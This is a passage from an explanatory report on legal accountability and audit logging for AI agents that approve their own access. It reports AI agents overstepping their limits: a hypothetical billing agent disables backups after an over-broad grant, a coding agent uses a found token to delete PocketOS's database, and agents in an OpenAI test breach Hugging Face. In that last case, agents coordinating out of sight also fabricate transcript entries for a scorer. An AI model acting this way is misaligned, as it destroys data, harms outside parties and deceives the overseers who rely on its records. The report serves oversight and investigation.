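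The court decided that it was the user who had entered Amazon's computers, which made the hacking claims against Perplexity look weak. It did not hold that a user's permission replaces the owner's, and it left open claims under contract and tort, the law of civil wrongs such as negligence. It also warned that the result could differ for a more autonomous agent, or for one whose maker's servers contact the website directly. The court was assessing Amazon's chances of winning, so this was not a final judgment.

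The warning about autonomy matters for agents that approve their own access. The assistant was carrying out specific acts for a user who had told it to shop. An agent that logged in to a part of the site its user had never mentioned would be harder to describe as the user's tool. Courts would then have to decide whether the agent's maker had entered the site or whether the user remained responsible for starting the agent.

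In September, the court left its ruling in place after Amazon tried again to block Perplexity. Amazon then relied more on its contracts. On 21 September, it filed an amended complaint accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, according to *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026). Amazon had also begun blocking Meta's assistant, Muse, whose users saw a notice that access by an unauthorised agent broke conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

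The Ninth Circuit's reasoning has a drawback for users, as the wording of the notice shows. If it is the user who enters the site, it may also be the user who breaks its terms. People who send an agent shopping probably don't expect to be held responsible for how it identifies itself to the shop.

In the latest ruling, on 1 December 2026, the trial judge dismissed part of the amended lawsuit but let Amazon's claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*, 2026). That ruling would fit the Ninth Circuit's test if the assistant reaches Amazon by a different route on those devices. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge had indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's own employees might be viable (Eslinger, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*, 2026). Neither side has won, and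 the case has not settled whether an owner can use its terms to keep out an agent that a customer has invited.

An internal approval gives the billing agent only the company's permission. The company's reviewer can let the agent use the company's login to a supplier's website, but can't waive a ban on agents in the supplier's terms or authorise the agent to use another customer's login.

### Advice from six agencies and from Singapore

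*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* deals with approvals much more directly. Cyber security agencies in Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued this guidance in May 2026. It is advisory, and under its disclaimer readers should not treat it as legal advice or rely on it in particular circumstances.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners illustrate the risks of excessive privileges with the example of an organisation that uses an agent to manage purchasing. The organisation gives the agent broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and reviews its permissions only at deployment. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow can then change contracts and approve payments. The records look legitimate because the actions come from a trusted agent.

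The agencies give an example of an accountability risk that can arise without an attacker. Several agents, each with information about only part of the task, approve payments together, and one payment is wrong. Because the logs are fragmented and the agents' reasoning is opaque, the organisation struggles to find the cause or assign responsibility. The agencies advise organisations to define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies, and to assign responsibility for errors clearly.

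The guidance comes close to banning self-approval. It tells developers not to let agents change their own privileges or start unapproved delegation "without explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains". This condition may apply only to delegation, which would make the ban on agents changing their own privileges absolute. If it applies to both, an agent could change its own privileges as long as the change expired and was recorded. The first reading fits the rest of the guidance better, because an expiry time limits how long an agent holds a permission but gives nobody else a chance to refuse it.

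Another recommendation is that designers or operators, not the agent system, should decide when an action needs human approval. Anthropic's Claude Code team departs from this for code changes, because a change that a model rates as low risk may need no human approver.

The agencies suggest approval by several agents for moderate-stakes actions, and by a person as well for high-stakes ones. Research on correlated errors suggests that the extra agents may add little. The agencies also advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. A company that followed this advice strictly would not let a model grant administrator roles.

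Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026. The framework asks organisations to limit what an agent can do before they deploy it, make people meaningfully accountable for it, use technical controls, and help users take responsibility for how they use it. Its basic position is that humans remain accountable for agents, however independently the agents work.

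To make that accountability meaningful, the framework recommends dividing responsibilities among the people, teams and outside suppliers involved, and setting checkpoints where a person must approve significant actions. It also warns about automation bias and recommends checking whether human oversight works. This check is useful because the testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw.

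Neither document gives a victim a right to compensation, but both can affect a lawsuit, because a court deciding what reasonable care required may consider official advice. A company that let an agent change its own privileges would then have to explain why it ignored a published warning from six agencies.

### The billing agent in two versions

Suppose the customer database fails a week after the billing agent switches off the backups. In one case, only the company loses anything, and it has to spend $200,000 rebuilding a week of its own sales notes. In another, a customer permanently loses the order records it stored in the database.

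| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Only the company is harmed | A customer is harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Moffatt* | Binding on its parties only | Not relevant | May help if the company told the customer that it made backups |
| California's AB 316 | Binding in civil cases under California law | Limits the vendor's defence if the company sues it | Limits the company's defence, and the vendor's |
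| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 | Binding law, but not yet applicable | Would not normally cover the agent | Would not normally cover the agent |
| US rules on internal control | Binding on companies listed in the US | Relevant if the accounts depend on the data | Relevant if the accounts depend on the data |
| Six-agency guidance and Singapore's framework | Advice | Useful in the company's own review | Possible evidence of what reasonable care required |

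In the first version, there may be no lawsuit, because the company that gave the agent its role also suffered the loss, and it can't sue software. The company can hold the agent's owner and the engineers to account internally, but these laws don't cover how to do that.

The company might sue the model's vendor. If California law applied, AB 316 would stop the vendor from arguing that its model had acted autonomously. The vendor could still argue that the company was at fault for letting a model grant administrator roles without a limit, and AB 316 expressly allows such evidence. The contract between them may also cap what the vendor must pay.

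In the second version, the customer can sue the company, and the strongest claim may have little to do with AI. If the contract promised daily backups, the company broke it when the backups stopped. Under the contract law of many places, it doesn't matter whether a careless engineer, a model or a burst pipe stopped them, unless the contract makes an exception. A clause that limits liability could still reduce the payment.

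If the contract didn't mention backups, the customer would probably have to show that the company was careless. In California, the company couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defence, so the dispute would be about what the company should have foreseen and prevented. The customer could point out that an administrator role allows almost any change, that model reviewers are known to grant too much access, and that a fixed rule would have prevented this grant. The company's best reply would be that the backups had nothing to do with the task.

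*Moffatt* would help a customer most if the company had stated on its website that it backed up customers' data every night. That statement would have been true when written and become false when the agent changed the setting. On the tribunal's reasoning, the company is responsible for the information on its website, and customers don't have to double-check it. The customer would still have to show that it relied on the statement and that the company had not taken reasonable care to keep it accurate.

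If the lost records included personal data covered by EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation would apply now, regardless of any change to the AI Act's dates. It requires appropriate security measures, including, where appropriate, the ability to restore access to personal data promptly after an incident. A company that let an agent switch off its only backups would struggle to show that it had met this duty, even if every permission in its system was valid.

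## What a record of the decision must contain

When a customer database fails and its backups turn out to have been switched off, an investigator has to find out why. The cloud provider's log gives the time of the change and the account that made it, but not who authorised it. The company also needs to store a decision record showing who asked for access, who or what approved it, on what grounds and with what limits.

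### From an investigator's questions to fields

An investigator will want to know who wanted the access, so the record must contain the user's name and their original request. The name alone isn't enough because a finance manager's name, for example, would appear beside everything a billing agent did for them. With the original request, anyone can compare the task with the result.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and notices that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse. The agent may have permission to pay that supplier that amount, but nobody asked it to renew the subscription, which commits the company to a contract. A log that covered only permissions would show nothing wrong with the payment.

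The record should also identify the agent, its software version and the particular task, since several copies of an agent may run at once.

The record should show whether a person, a fixed rule or a model made the decision and, if it was a model, which version. If a standing approval covered the request, the record should identify the person who gave that approval. The record also has to show who last changed the reviewer's instructions, because the other fields would not reveal that an agent had written the instructions for its own reviewer.

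The record must also state which version of the policy was in force when the decision was made, and the company must keep its old versions. Otherwise, an investigator may read the current policy and find a ban on administrator roles that an engineer added the day after the incident.

The remaining fields are the information the approver had, the access requested, the access granted, when that access was due to expire, and what the agent did with it. A shared reference number links these entries. The company should also record when access actually ended, because someone may withdraw it early or extend it.

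Published lists of minimum fields leave some of this out. Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization*, a draft for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, ask for these entries:

- the agent's identifier, and the user or system it acts for
- the resource, the action requested and the decision
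- the time and a reference number
- any risk assessment that influenced the decision
- any later withdrawal of access, and its cause

This list doesn't include who or what approved the request, so a company that recorded only the minimum couldn't tell whether a person or a model had granted the administrator role. OpenAI does list required approvals, the relevant policy and the effect of each action, but not the approving model's version or when the access expires.

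### The billing agent's log, written twice

Suppose the billing agent works through an administrator account called "ops-admin", which it shares with several scripts and two engineers. The cloud provider's log has one relevant line:

| Time | Account | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 10:09 | ops-admin | Daily backups of customer database switched off |

This shows what happened and when. Anyone who knew the password could have made the change, so the investigator would probably start by questioning the two engineers. There is also no access request, because the shared account already had every permission the agent needed.

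Now suppose the agent has its own identity and the company keeps full records:

| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reference number | 4471 | Which entries belong together? |
| User | Finance manager | Who wanted this? |
| User's request | "Get me last month's cloud bill" | What did they want? |
| Agent | Billing agent, version 2.3 | Which agent asked? |
| Role requested | Read-only billing role | What access did it ask for? |
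| Approver | Model reviewer, version 5.1 | Who or what approved? |
| Policy | Version 14, last changed by the platform engineer | Under which rules, and who controlled them? |
| Information supplied | The agent's request and a list of roles | What did the approver know? |
| Reason given | "This role can read bills" | On what grounds? |
| Role granted | Administrator | What access did the agent get? |
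| Expiry | 18:00 the same day | For how long? |
| Action at 10:06 | Read last month's bill | What did the agent do with the access? |
| Action at 10:09 | Switched off daily backups of customer database | What did the agent do with the access? |

The role granted is much broader than the role requested, so the excess came from the reviewer. If both entries had been "Administrator", the investigator would also have to ask why the agent requested so much access. The reviewer's reason would justify any role that includes billing, and the reviewer never received the manager's message. The investigator can check whether version 14 of the policy allowed administrator roles, and knows which engineer to ask about it.

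The expiry time shows that the company limited the grant, but the backups stayed off after the agent lost its role at 18:00. OpenAI recommends reviewing any lasting effects when temporary authority ends. Such a review would have given the company a chance to notice the problem the same evening.

Even the fuller log doesn't include the agent's reason for switching off the backups. The agent's messages from that morning may contain one, but a reviewer would still have to decide whether to believe it.

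### Why the agent needs its own identity

Most of the second log depends on the agent having its own name. In its August 2026 post, NIST warned that shared credentials can lead to security, privacy and legal problems, especially in financial transactions and the sharing of health information.

Agents that operate a web browser are particularly hard to tell apart from their users because they click the same buttons, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards.

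NIST adds that agents running under an employee's account on a laptop are hard to list in a central register. An agent can also get a user's password partway through a task by asking the user to type it in. The agent can then impersonate the user, and its actions will be logged as the user's.

NIST began this work in February 2026 with a concept paper by Booth and colleagues, and took comments until 2 April. Booth and colleagues asked how agents could verifiably log both their actions and their intent, and whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with each task. They proposed a practice guide with a worked example built from commercial products. The project would at first cover only agents inside organisations, not unknown agents from outside.

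The August post, which drew on the comments, recommends that organisations use existing identity standards now instead of waiting for new ones. It also announces further posts, an online resource hub and formal publications. NIST had issued its warning by then, but it was still planning the detailed guidance and had not yet published its worked example.

### A token that names the user and the agent

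OAuth is an existing standard that lets software use part of someone's account without their password. A server run by the company or its identity provider gives the software an access token, a temporary credential that specifies what the holder may do. The software presents the token to the system it needs to use.

Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, in *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, an IETF standard also known as RFC 8693, define a way to trade one token for another. The billing agent sends the server a token that represents the finance manager and another that represents the agent. The server checks both, then issues a new token for the billing system. Its contents might be:

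```
{
  "sub": "finance-manager",
  "act": { "sub": "billing-agent" },
  "aud": "cloud-billing",
  "scope": "read-bills",
  "exp": 1796295600
}
```

The "sub" field, short for subject, names the person whose authority the agent is using. The "act" field, short for actor, names the agent. The other fields limit the token to reading bills in the billing system before 11:00 UTC on 3 December 2026, a time written in the standard's format as seconds since 1970. The billing system can copy both names into its log.

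The standard also permits impersonation, so adopting it doesn't guarantee this result. If the agent sends only the manager's token, the new token can name only the manager, and the billing system can't tell that an agent is using the token. Even if the agent also sends its own token, the server's policy determines whether the new token names both the manager and the agent. A company therefore needs to check what its tokens contain.

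The standard also has a "may_act" field, which names a party entitled to act for the subject. If the manager's token lists the billing agent there, the server can confirm the arrangement before issuing anything. This would be useful evidence of a standing approval, though the record would still have to show who set it up.

The company still needs a decision record because the token names the user and the agent, but the standard has no field for the model reviewer that approved the access or for its reasons. Cancelling the manager's token doesn't automatically cancel the one the agent received in exchange, so the company has to carry out and record each cancellation separately.

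Tokens are also designed for agents that work for one person at a time. South points out that an agent in a team's chat channel may serve several people with different permissions, and that no popular protocol supports this. If three people discuss a bill and the agent then opens it, the company has to decide whom to name in the "sub" field. The safest choice is probably to name the person whose message prompted the action and include a reference to the whole conversation in the decision record.

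### Approving one action on one resource

A scope such as "read-bills" covers every bill. Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, in *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, another IETF standard, known as RFC 9396, let software describe what it wants in much more detail. Their main example is a payment of €123.50 to a named merchant's account. The billing agent's request could be equally specific:

```
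{
  "type": "cloud-bill",
  "actions": ["read"],
  "identifier": "november-2026"
}
```

An approver who accepts this request has approved reading one bill. The server attaches the approved details to the token and makes them available to the billing system, which can refuse any other request. An investigator can later compare those details with what the agent did.

The details granted may differ from those requested. A user might approve less than the software requested, or choose which bank accounts it can access. The decision record should therefore include both the requested and the granted details, as the second log does with its two roles.

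But a precise format doesn't ensure a narrow request. In one of the standard's examples, the software requests a privilege called "admin", which covers every function of the service. The standard also has no general method for determining whether one request covers more access than another, because the meaning of each field depends on the service. Someone who understands the cloud provider's permissions has to write that comparison.

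Some agents ask for confirmation in their own window, with an "Allow" button. Kasselman and colleagues don't accept a click there as authorisation by itself. They want the agent to turn it into a formal request to the authorisation server, which can, for example, send a notification to the user's phone. The server then has its own record of the answer, so the investigator doesn't have to rely on the agent's account of what the user clicked. They acknowledge that the existing protocol for this isn't well suited to confirmations in the middle of a task.

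### Recording a chain of agents

If the billing agent creates a sub-agent to add up storage charges, the standard for token exchange can record both by placing one "act" field inside another:

```
"act": {
  "sub": "storage-sub-agent",
  "act": { "sub": "billing-agent" }
}
```

The outer name is the agent acting now, and the inner name is the agent that came before it. The billing system may use only the current agent and the token's main fields to decide whether to allow an action. The earlier names are there for information.

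*Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) identifies two weaknesses in this chain. It shows who passed on authority but not the limits at each step, so an investigator can't check that each delegation only narrowed the agent's authority. The authorisation server also writes the chain alone, without proof that the billing agent agreed to delegate anything.

One proposal extends the record of each step in a chain of delegation to include the names of both agents, the time, the limits and a reference to the person's original consent. The server signs every step cryptographically. The delegating agent should sign too, though this is optional. Having both signatures would make it hard for either the server or the agent to invent or deny a delegation alone. The proposal covers only chains that run in a single line, not those in which two branches meet at the same agent.

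Two other drafts address the lack of common rules. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) notes that the standard doesn't specify how to preserve, extend or check a chain over several exchanges, including whether an agent that exchanges tokens twice should appear twice. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) notes that there is no consistent way to show what kind of actor a name refers to. An investigator could mistake an agent called "Alex" for an employee.

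None of these three proposals is a standard. IETF drafts expire after at most six months unless someone renews them. McGuinness's April version expired on 1 November 2026, and the June versions of the other two expire in December. The draft by Kasselman and colleagues has progressed further. An IETF working group adopted it and had replaced it with its own draft by September. Adoption means the group has agreed to develop the text, not that it has approved it. A company that wants a full record of a chain today has to build part of that record itself.

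Even a perfect chain of delegation would omit some agents that affected the decision. In the earlier example of three agents, the triage agent's summary decided the outcome, but the agent would not appear in the chain because it never held or passed on authority over the customer database.

Surapani and colleagues keep two maps of a system, one showing who gave authority to whom and the other showing where information came from and went. Tokens help with the authority map, but the triage agent would appear only on the information map, so the decision record has to name the source of whatever the approver relied on.

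### How OpenAI uses Codex's logs

OpenAI (2026) explained in May how its security team investigates unusual behaviour by Codex. Ordinary security software might report that a program started, a file changed or something tried to connect to the network, but it doesn't show whether a user asked for the action.

Codex can export logs of users' prompts, approval decisions, the results of each tool it used, and the network connections its rules allowed or blocked. When an alert arrives, an AI model reads these logs and compares the user's request with what Codex did. It passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether Codex behaved as expected, made a harmless mistake or did something that needs a fuller investigation.

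The investigator can answer several of their questions from these logs. The prompt shows what the user wanted, the approval decision shows that something allowed the action, and the result shows what followed. OpenAI also requires its employees to log in to Codex through the company's ChatGPT workspace, which ties the activity to an account the company manages.

The log must show whether the user approved a single action or that type of action for the rest of the session, since Codex allows both. Suppose a user approves an upload for the whole session and Codex then makes 30 more. If the log doesn't distinguish the two kinds of approval, a reader could conclude that nobody approved the later uploads, or that the user considered each one.

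OpenAI documents fixed rules well. Each of its sample rules has a "justification" field, and in one the reason given for permitting a command is that it only reads proposed code changes. An investigator who finds that a rule allowed an action can see why someone wrote the rule and whether the action fits that purpose.

For decisions by the model reviewer, the published description doesn't mention the reviewer's version or the exact material it received, both of which are fields in the billing agent's second log. Codex sends the reviewer the planned action and "recent context", which changes from one request to the next, so the company can't work out later what the reviewer received unless it kept a copy. OpenAI's sample settings explicitly turn on prompt logging. A company that left prompts out of its logs would have a record of approvals but not of the requests they were meant to serve.

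### What the approver had in front of it

If the billing agent's log contained only the word "approved", the company could not tell what information the reviewer had received. The reviewer might have received the manager's message and a full description of the administrator role and still made a poor decision, in which case the company should question its choice of reviewer. Or it might have received only the words "billing access, low risk". Any reviewer might then have made the same mistake, and the company should question whoever designed the request.

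This applies to people too. If a prompt showed an engineer only a long command, the engineer may have had no practical way to know that the command would stop the backups. Blaming the engineer because the log shows their approval would make them a moral crumple zone. NIST warns that approval fatigue undermines the accountability that approvals are meant to provide.

OpenAI recommends showing reviewers the proposed effect, the resource it would affect and the destination of any data, not just a familiar service's name. A company should store what it showed the reviewer. A detailed token can't replace that record, because Lodderstedt and colleagues let each organisation decide how its consent screen presents the details. The token could specify one bill while the screen read "Allow billing agent to continue?"

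When a person decides on a request, the record should include the text on the screen and the times at which the prompt appeared and the person answered. Approval of an administrator role after one second is poor evidence of a considered decision. A slow answer is less conclusive, since the person may have been away from the screen.

When a model makes the decision, the company should keep the full input, the instructions, the model version and the answer. It can't count on recreating the decision later, because the model may answer the same question differently and the vendor may have withdrawn that version. The record should also show what the model didn't receive. For example, Claude Code's reviewer, unlike Codex's, doesn't read the agent's explanations, so the full conversation would give an investigator a misleading picture of what that reviewer received.

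### Privacy, secrets and storage

A record this detailed can harm the people in it. The finance manager may have mentioned a colleague's illness in the same message as the request for the bill. Response times can reveal fatigue, but an employer could also use them to rank its staff. South warns that the records an auditor needs to trace an agent also make it possible to follow a person across services and profile their behaviour.

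Jones and colleagues advise including only necessary data in tokens, and allow a pseudonym in place of the user's name. A company could do the same in its logs and keep the list of real names where only investigators can reach it. South also describes cryptographic methods that could let an agent prove it has authority without revealing its identity, but fitting these to existing standards remains difficult.

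Logs can also leak secrets. A user may paste a password into a prompt, or a tool may return one in its results. The access token is also dangerous to store, because someone who copies it may be able to use it until it expires. Kasselman and colleagues repeat the standard advice to log an identifier for the token instead, or a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from it. Investigators can use the hash to match a token to an action, but it can't be used to log in.

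Removing secrets from the record takes judgement, because a filter that removes too much may delete the detail that explains a decision. If the reviewer approved a request after reading a file that contained a password, the record should keep the rest of the file and mark where the password was. OpenAI similarly recommends keeping references and the details of each decision while limiting how much content a company collects.

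Storing the reviewer's input for each decision should take little disk space. In OpenAI's snapshot, 720 of every 10,000 Codex actions needed a decision from the reviewer. If a large company's agents took a million actions a day, the same share needed review, and the input to each review was 50 kilobytes, or several thousand words, the company would store 3.6 gigabytes a day. That is about 1.3 terabytes a year, which fits on one ordinary disk. Storing as much text for every action would take about 18 terabytes a year. Protecting that much sensitive text and finding the right entry in it would cost more than the disks.

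A reasonable compromise is to keep two stores. The first holds a short record of the names, versions, roles, times and reference numbers, which the company keeps for years. The second holds the prompts and the approver's evidence, with stricter access and an earlier deletion date, subject to any legal minimum retention period.

Deleting the evidence limits what an investigator can learn later. If the company deletes it after 30 days and nobody notices the missing backups until day 90, the investigator will know that the reviewer approved an administrator role but not what the reviewer had read. The company can reduce this risk by setting the deletion date according to the access granted. It can delete evidence for a one-hour permission to read a single invoice after a month, but it should keep evidence for an administrator role for at least as long as damage from that role could stay hidden.

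## Whether the record can be trusted

The administrator role that let the billing agent switch off the backups might also have let it delete the log entry recording that action. In many cloud accounts, an administrator can turn off logging or erase old logs. An agent that can approve its own access is a greater risk because it may be able to grant itself any permission it needs to change the record.

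### Who should write and keep the log

Separation of duties applies to records as well as approvals. The system that carries out an action, not the agent that requested it, should write the log entry. In the billing example, the cloud provider's software should log the change to the backups, and the software that runs the reviewer should log the grant. The company can keep the agent's own notes too, but only as the agent's version of events.

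The company should copy each entry immediately to a store in a separate account. The agent, its reviewer and the engineers who run them should not be able to change or delete anything there. A team that doesn't run agents, such as internal audit, should control the store. The store also needs an alarm that goes off when entries stop arriving, because someone who can't delete an entry may still be able to keep the next one from being recorded.

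Two logs kept by different organisations are harder to falsify than one. The cloud provider has its own log of changes to the account, and the company has its decision records. If an auditor compares them and finds a change that no grant covers, either someone bypassed the approval process or a decision record is missing.

### How a hash chain exposes changes

The same text always produces the same hash, or fingerprint, and changing even one letter produces a different one. In a hash chain, each log entry stores the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash covers both its text and that stored value:

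hₙ = H(textₙ, hₙ₋₁)

Here H is the hash function and n is the entry's position in the log. The billing agent's log might have three entries. (These four-character hashes are made up. SHA-256, a widely used function, produces 64 characters.)

| Entry | Text | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:05 Reviewer grants administrator role | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 10:06 Billing agent reads last month's bill | 7c1e | a94b |
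| 3 | 10:09 Billing agent switches off daily backups | a94b | 20f6 |

Suppose someone edits entry 1 to say that the reviewer granted a read-only role. An auditor who recalculates the entry's hash gets, say, 51d0, but entry 2 still stores 7c1e, so the auditor knows something has changed. To hide the edit, the forger has to put 51d0 in entry 2, which changes that entry's hash, and then update the hash stored in entry 3.

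A forger who controls the whole log can recompute the hashes in a moment. Every link in the chain is then valid again, but the last hash is no longer 20f6. The company will notice only if somebody else has a copy of the original hash. Without that copy, someone could also delete entry 3, the last one, and the two remaining entries would still form a valid chain.

Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking records in this way in their 1991 paper *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*. Their company, Surety, later printed a hash every week in the New York Times, so a forger would have had to alter every surviving copy of the newspaper. A company could get much the same protection by sending its latest hash to an outside auditor every hour, though a forger could still rewrite anything logged since the last hash was sent.

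Even an intact chain can't show that a log is complete or true. If the agent had switched off the backups through a tool that writes nothing to this log, entry 3 would never have existed, and entries 1 and 2 would still pass every check. An entry can also be false when it is written. If the triage agent posts "approved by security" when nobody in security has seen the request, the chain will preserve that statement. An investigator may find a missing entry by comparing the log with someone else's, but to catch a false approval they have to ask the security team.

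### An agent's explanation as evidence

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. According to the founder, Jer Crane, the agent was Cursor, running a Claude model. It was doing a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider.

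Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment, had not checked, and had broken its rules. News reports quoted this "confession" as if it explained the cause.

But the model wrote the reply after the event. A model can reread the earlier conversation, but it has at best a limited ability to examine how it chose an action. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a Claude model how it had added 36 and 59. It described carrying the one. The researchers had traced its internal calculations and found a different method, in which one part estimated the total while another worked out the last digit.

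An investigator can check some of the PocketOS agent's reply. Railway's log can confirm the deletion, and the conversation shows whether anyone asked for it, but nobody can check the agent's claim that it guessed in the same way. Even if it did guess, this doesn't explain why a wrong guess did so much damage. Other facts help explain that, and they don't depend on the agent's confession. By Crane's account, PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token could also delete volumes. Railway's system deleted the volume without asking for confirmation, and it kept the backups in the same volume as the data.

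An agent's report can also mislead by leaving something out, such as an obstacle that blocked its work. Investigators need to know about obstacles because an agent that meets one may look for more access, as the PocketOS agent did. A report that mentions no obstacles is therefore weak evidence that the agent stayed within its permissions.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act. This reasoning is better evidence than a later explanation because it may have shaped the action, but it can be incomplete. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, and when the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39%. One kind of hint stated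 that the model had gained unauthorised access to the answer. Claude's reasoning mentioned this kind 41% of the time and R1's 19%.

Those models are old now, and a model can use a hint without writing anything down. But in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors* (2025), Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was hard enough that they needed to work through it in writing. A long search for a way around a missing permission is probably closer to that kind of task than to using a hint.

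Investigators can therefore learn more from what an agent's reasoning contains than from what it omits. If the billing agent had written "nobody asked about the backups, but this will cut the bill", it would be hard to argue that the agent had misread the request. If its reasoning never mentioned the manager's request, the investigator couldn't conclude that the request hadn't influenced the agent.

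### Running the agent again

An investigator might give the same agent the same task again to see whether it makes the same decision. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the result may differ. Turning the randomness off doesn't always make the results identical. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent a model the same prompt 1,000 times with random choice switched off and got 80 different answers. The server processed requests in groups of varying size, which slightly changed the arithmetic. With redesigned software, all 1,000 answers were identical, but this helps an investigator only if the agent was already running on such software when the incident happened.

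The investigator would also have to recreate the conditions the agent acted in. The billing agent switched off the backups after seeing their cost, which may have changed since. If other agents were involved, the investigator would also have to recreate their messages in the same order.

Reruns can still show how often an agent does something. If it switches off backups in 2% of runs, the chance of seeing this at least once in n runs is 1 − 0.98ⁿ, which is about 64% for 50 runs and reaches 95% only at 149. So a few uneventful reruns prove very little. If the agent switches off the backups repeatedly, the company can't easily call the original incident a one-off, but it still won't know why the agent did it that time.

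### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during an internal test. The investigation is a good test of how far records can be trusted, although the case didn't involve self-approval, since nobody had approved the agents' access. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices by two researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

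The investigators worked mainly from a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and raw reasoning. They couldn't search OpenAI's systems directly and had to request data.

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. To find out how much was missing, the investigators took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcripts of the agents that wrote them. Of the 15 messages that concerned the attack, they could trace only three, though OpenAI later traced six. OpenAI then supplied a much larger set, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. In a new sample of 100 messages, the investigators found the exact action behind 93 and the likely source of another six.

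This test worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records. Without the board, the investigators would have had much more trouble discovering that the first set of transcripts left out most of the attack.

Matching messages to transcripts also helped to establish who had written what. Any agent could post under any name, and one admitted to impersonating another by accident. Some agents responded by signing their messages cryptographically. By the end of 13 July, 19 agents had posted keys and there were 429 signed messages. A signature could show that two messages came from the holder of the same key, but not that the holder was entitled to give orders. Access logs might not have distinguished between agents either. Until early July, many research workloads had shared one credential for the service that agents used as a message board, according to OpenAI's technical report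 on the incident.

The transcripts didn't record when each action happened, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen the actual time. When they tested this method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds and the largest was about nine hours. Even an error of a few seconds could matter in a dispute over whether an approval came before or after an action.

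The agents also had a reason to falsify their transcripts, because they believed an automated scorer would read them. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries, such as a command that never ran or output the agent made up. A hash chain wouldn't have exposed these, because they were false when the system recorded them. Every false entry the investigators found was a small, obvious test, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

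OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding, because the false entries were in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may be referring to a different set of logs. The two reports came out on the same day, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report or agreed to check its claims.

Resets of the agents' computing environments erased records of an estimated 3–4% of their activity, and some transcripts ended early. The investigators believed they had records of slightly more than 90% of what the agents did on the board. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator access to the system that hosted it. The investigators thought it unlikely that agents had altered the messages, but a copy stored out of the agents' reach from the start would have let them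 check.

The text was far too long for three people to read, so they gave most of it to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Hjalmar Wijk, METR's chief scientist, called its analysis "very credulous" in The Indian Express's *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious code change to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that even the first may have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change. Those agents had no authority over Hugging Face's code, so their approval should not have counted.

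The agents' reasoning was often frank. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra" (Hugging Face's systems). The agents may have been so open because they seemed not to expect the scorer to read their reasoning. If later models learn to expect readers, their reasoning could become less reliable evidence.

The investigators couldn't question or rerun the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. They never learned why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time on 12 July. OpenAI had also limited the investigation to events up to 13 July and ruled out examining how the behaviour arose in training. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to search training data for similar incidents. For more thorough investigations, METR suggests removing parts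 of the data to see how the model's behaviour changes.

OpenAI had received warnings before the attack. After a security alert on 27 June, its staff found the same kind of test, but the on-call team advised that there was no need to stop it. After another alert on 5 July, staff found signs that someone had taken administrator control of the service behind the message board. They shut down and rebuilt the service, and the tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack only on 20 July, after finding Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials in its own response to the attack, a match that neither company could have made from its own records alone.

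### The Australian government portal

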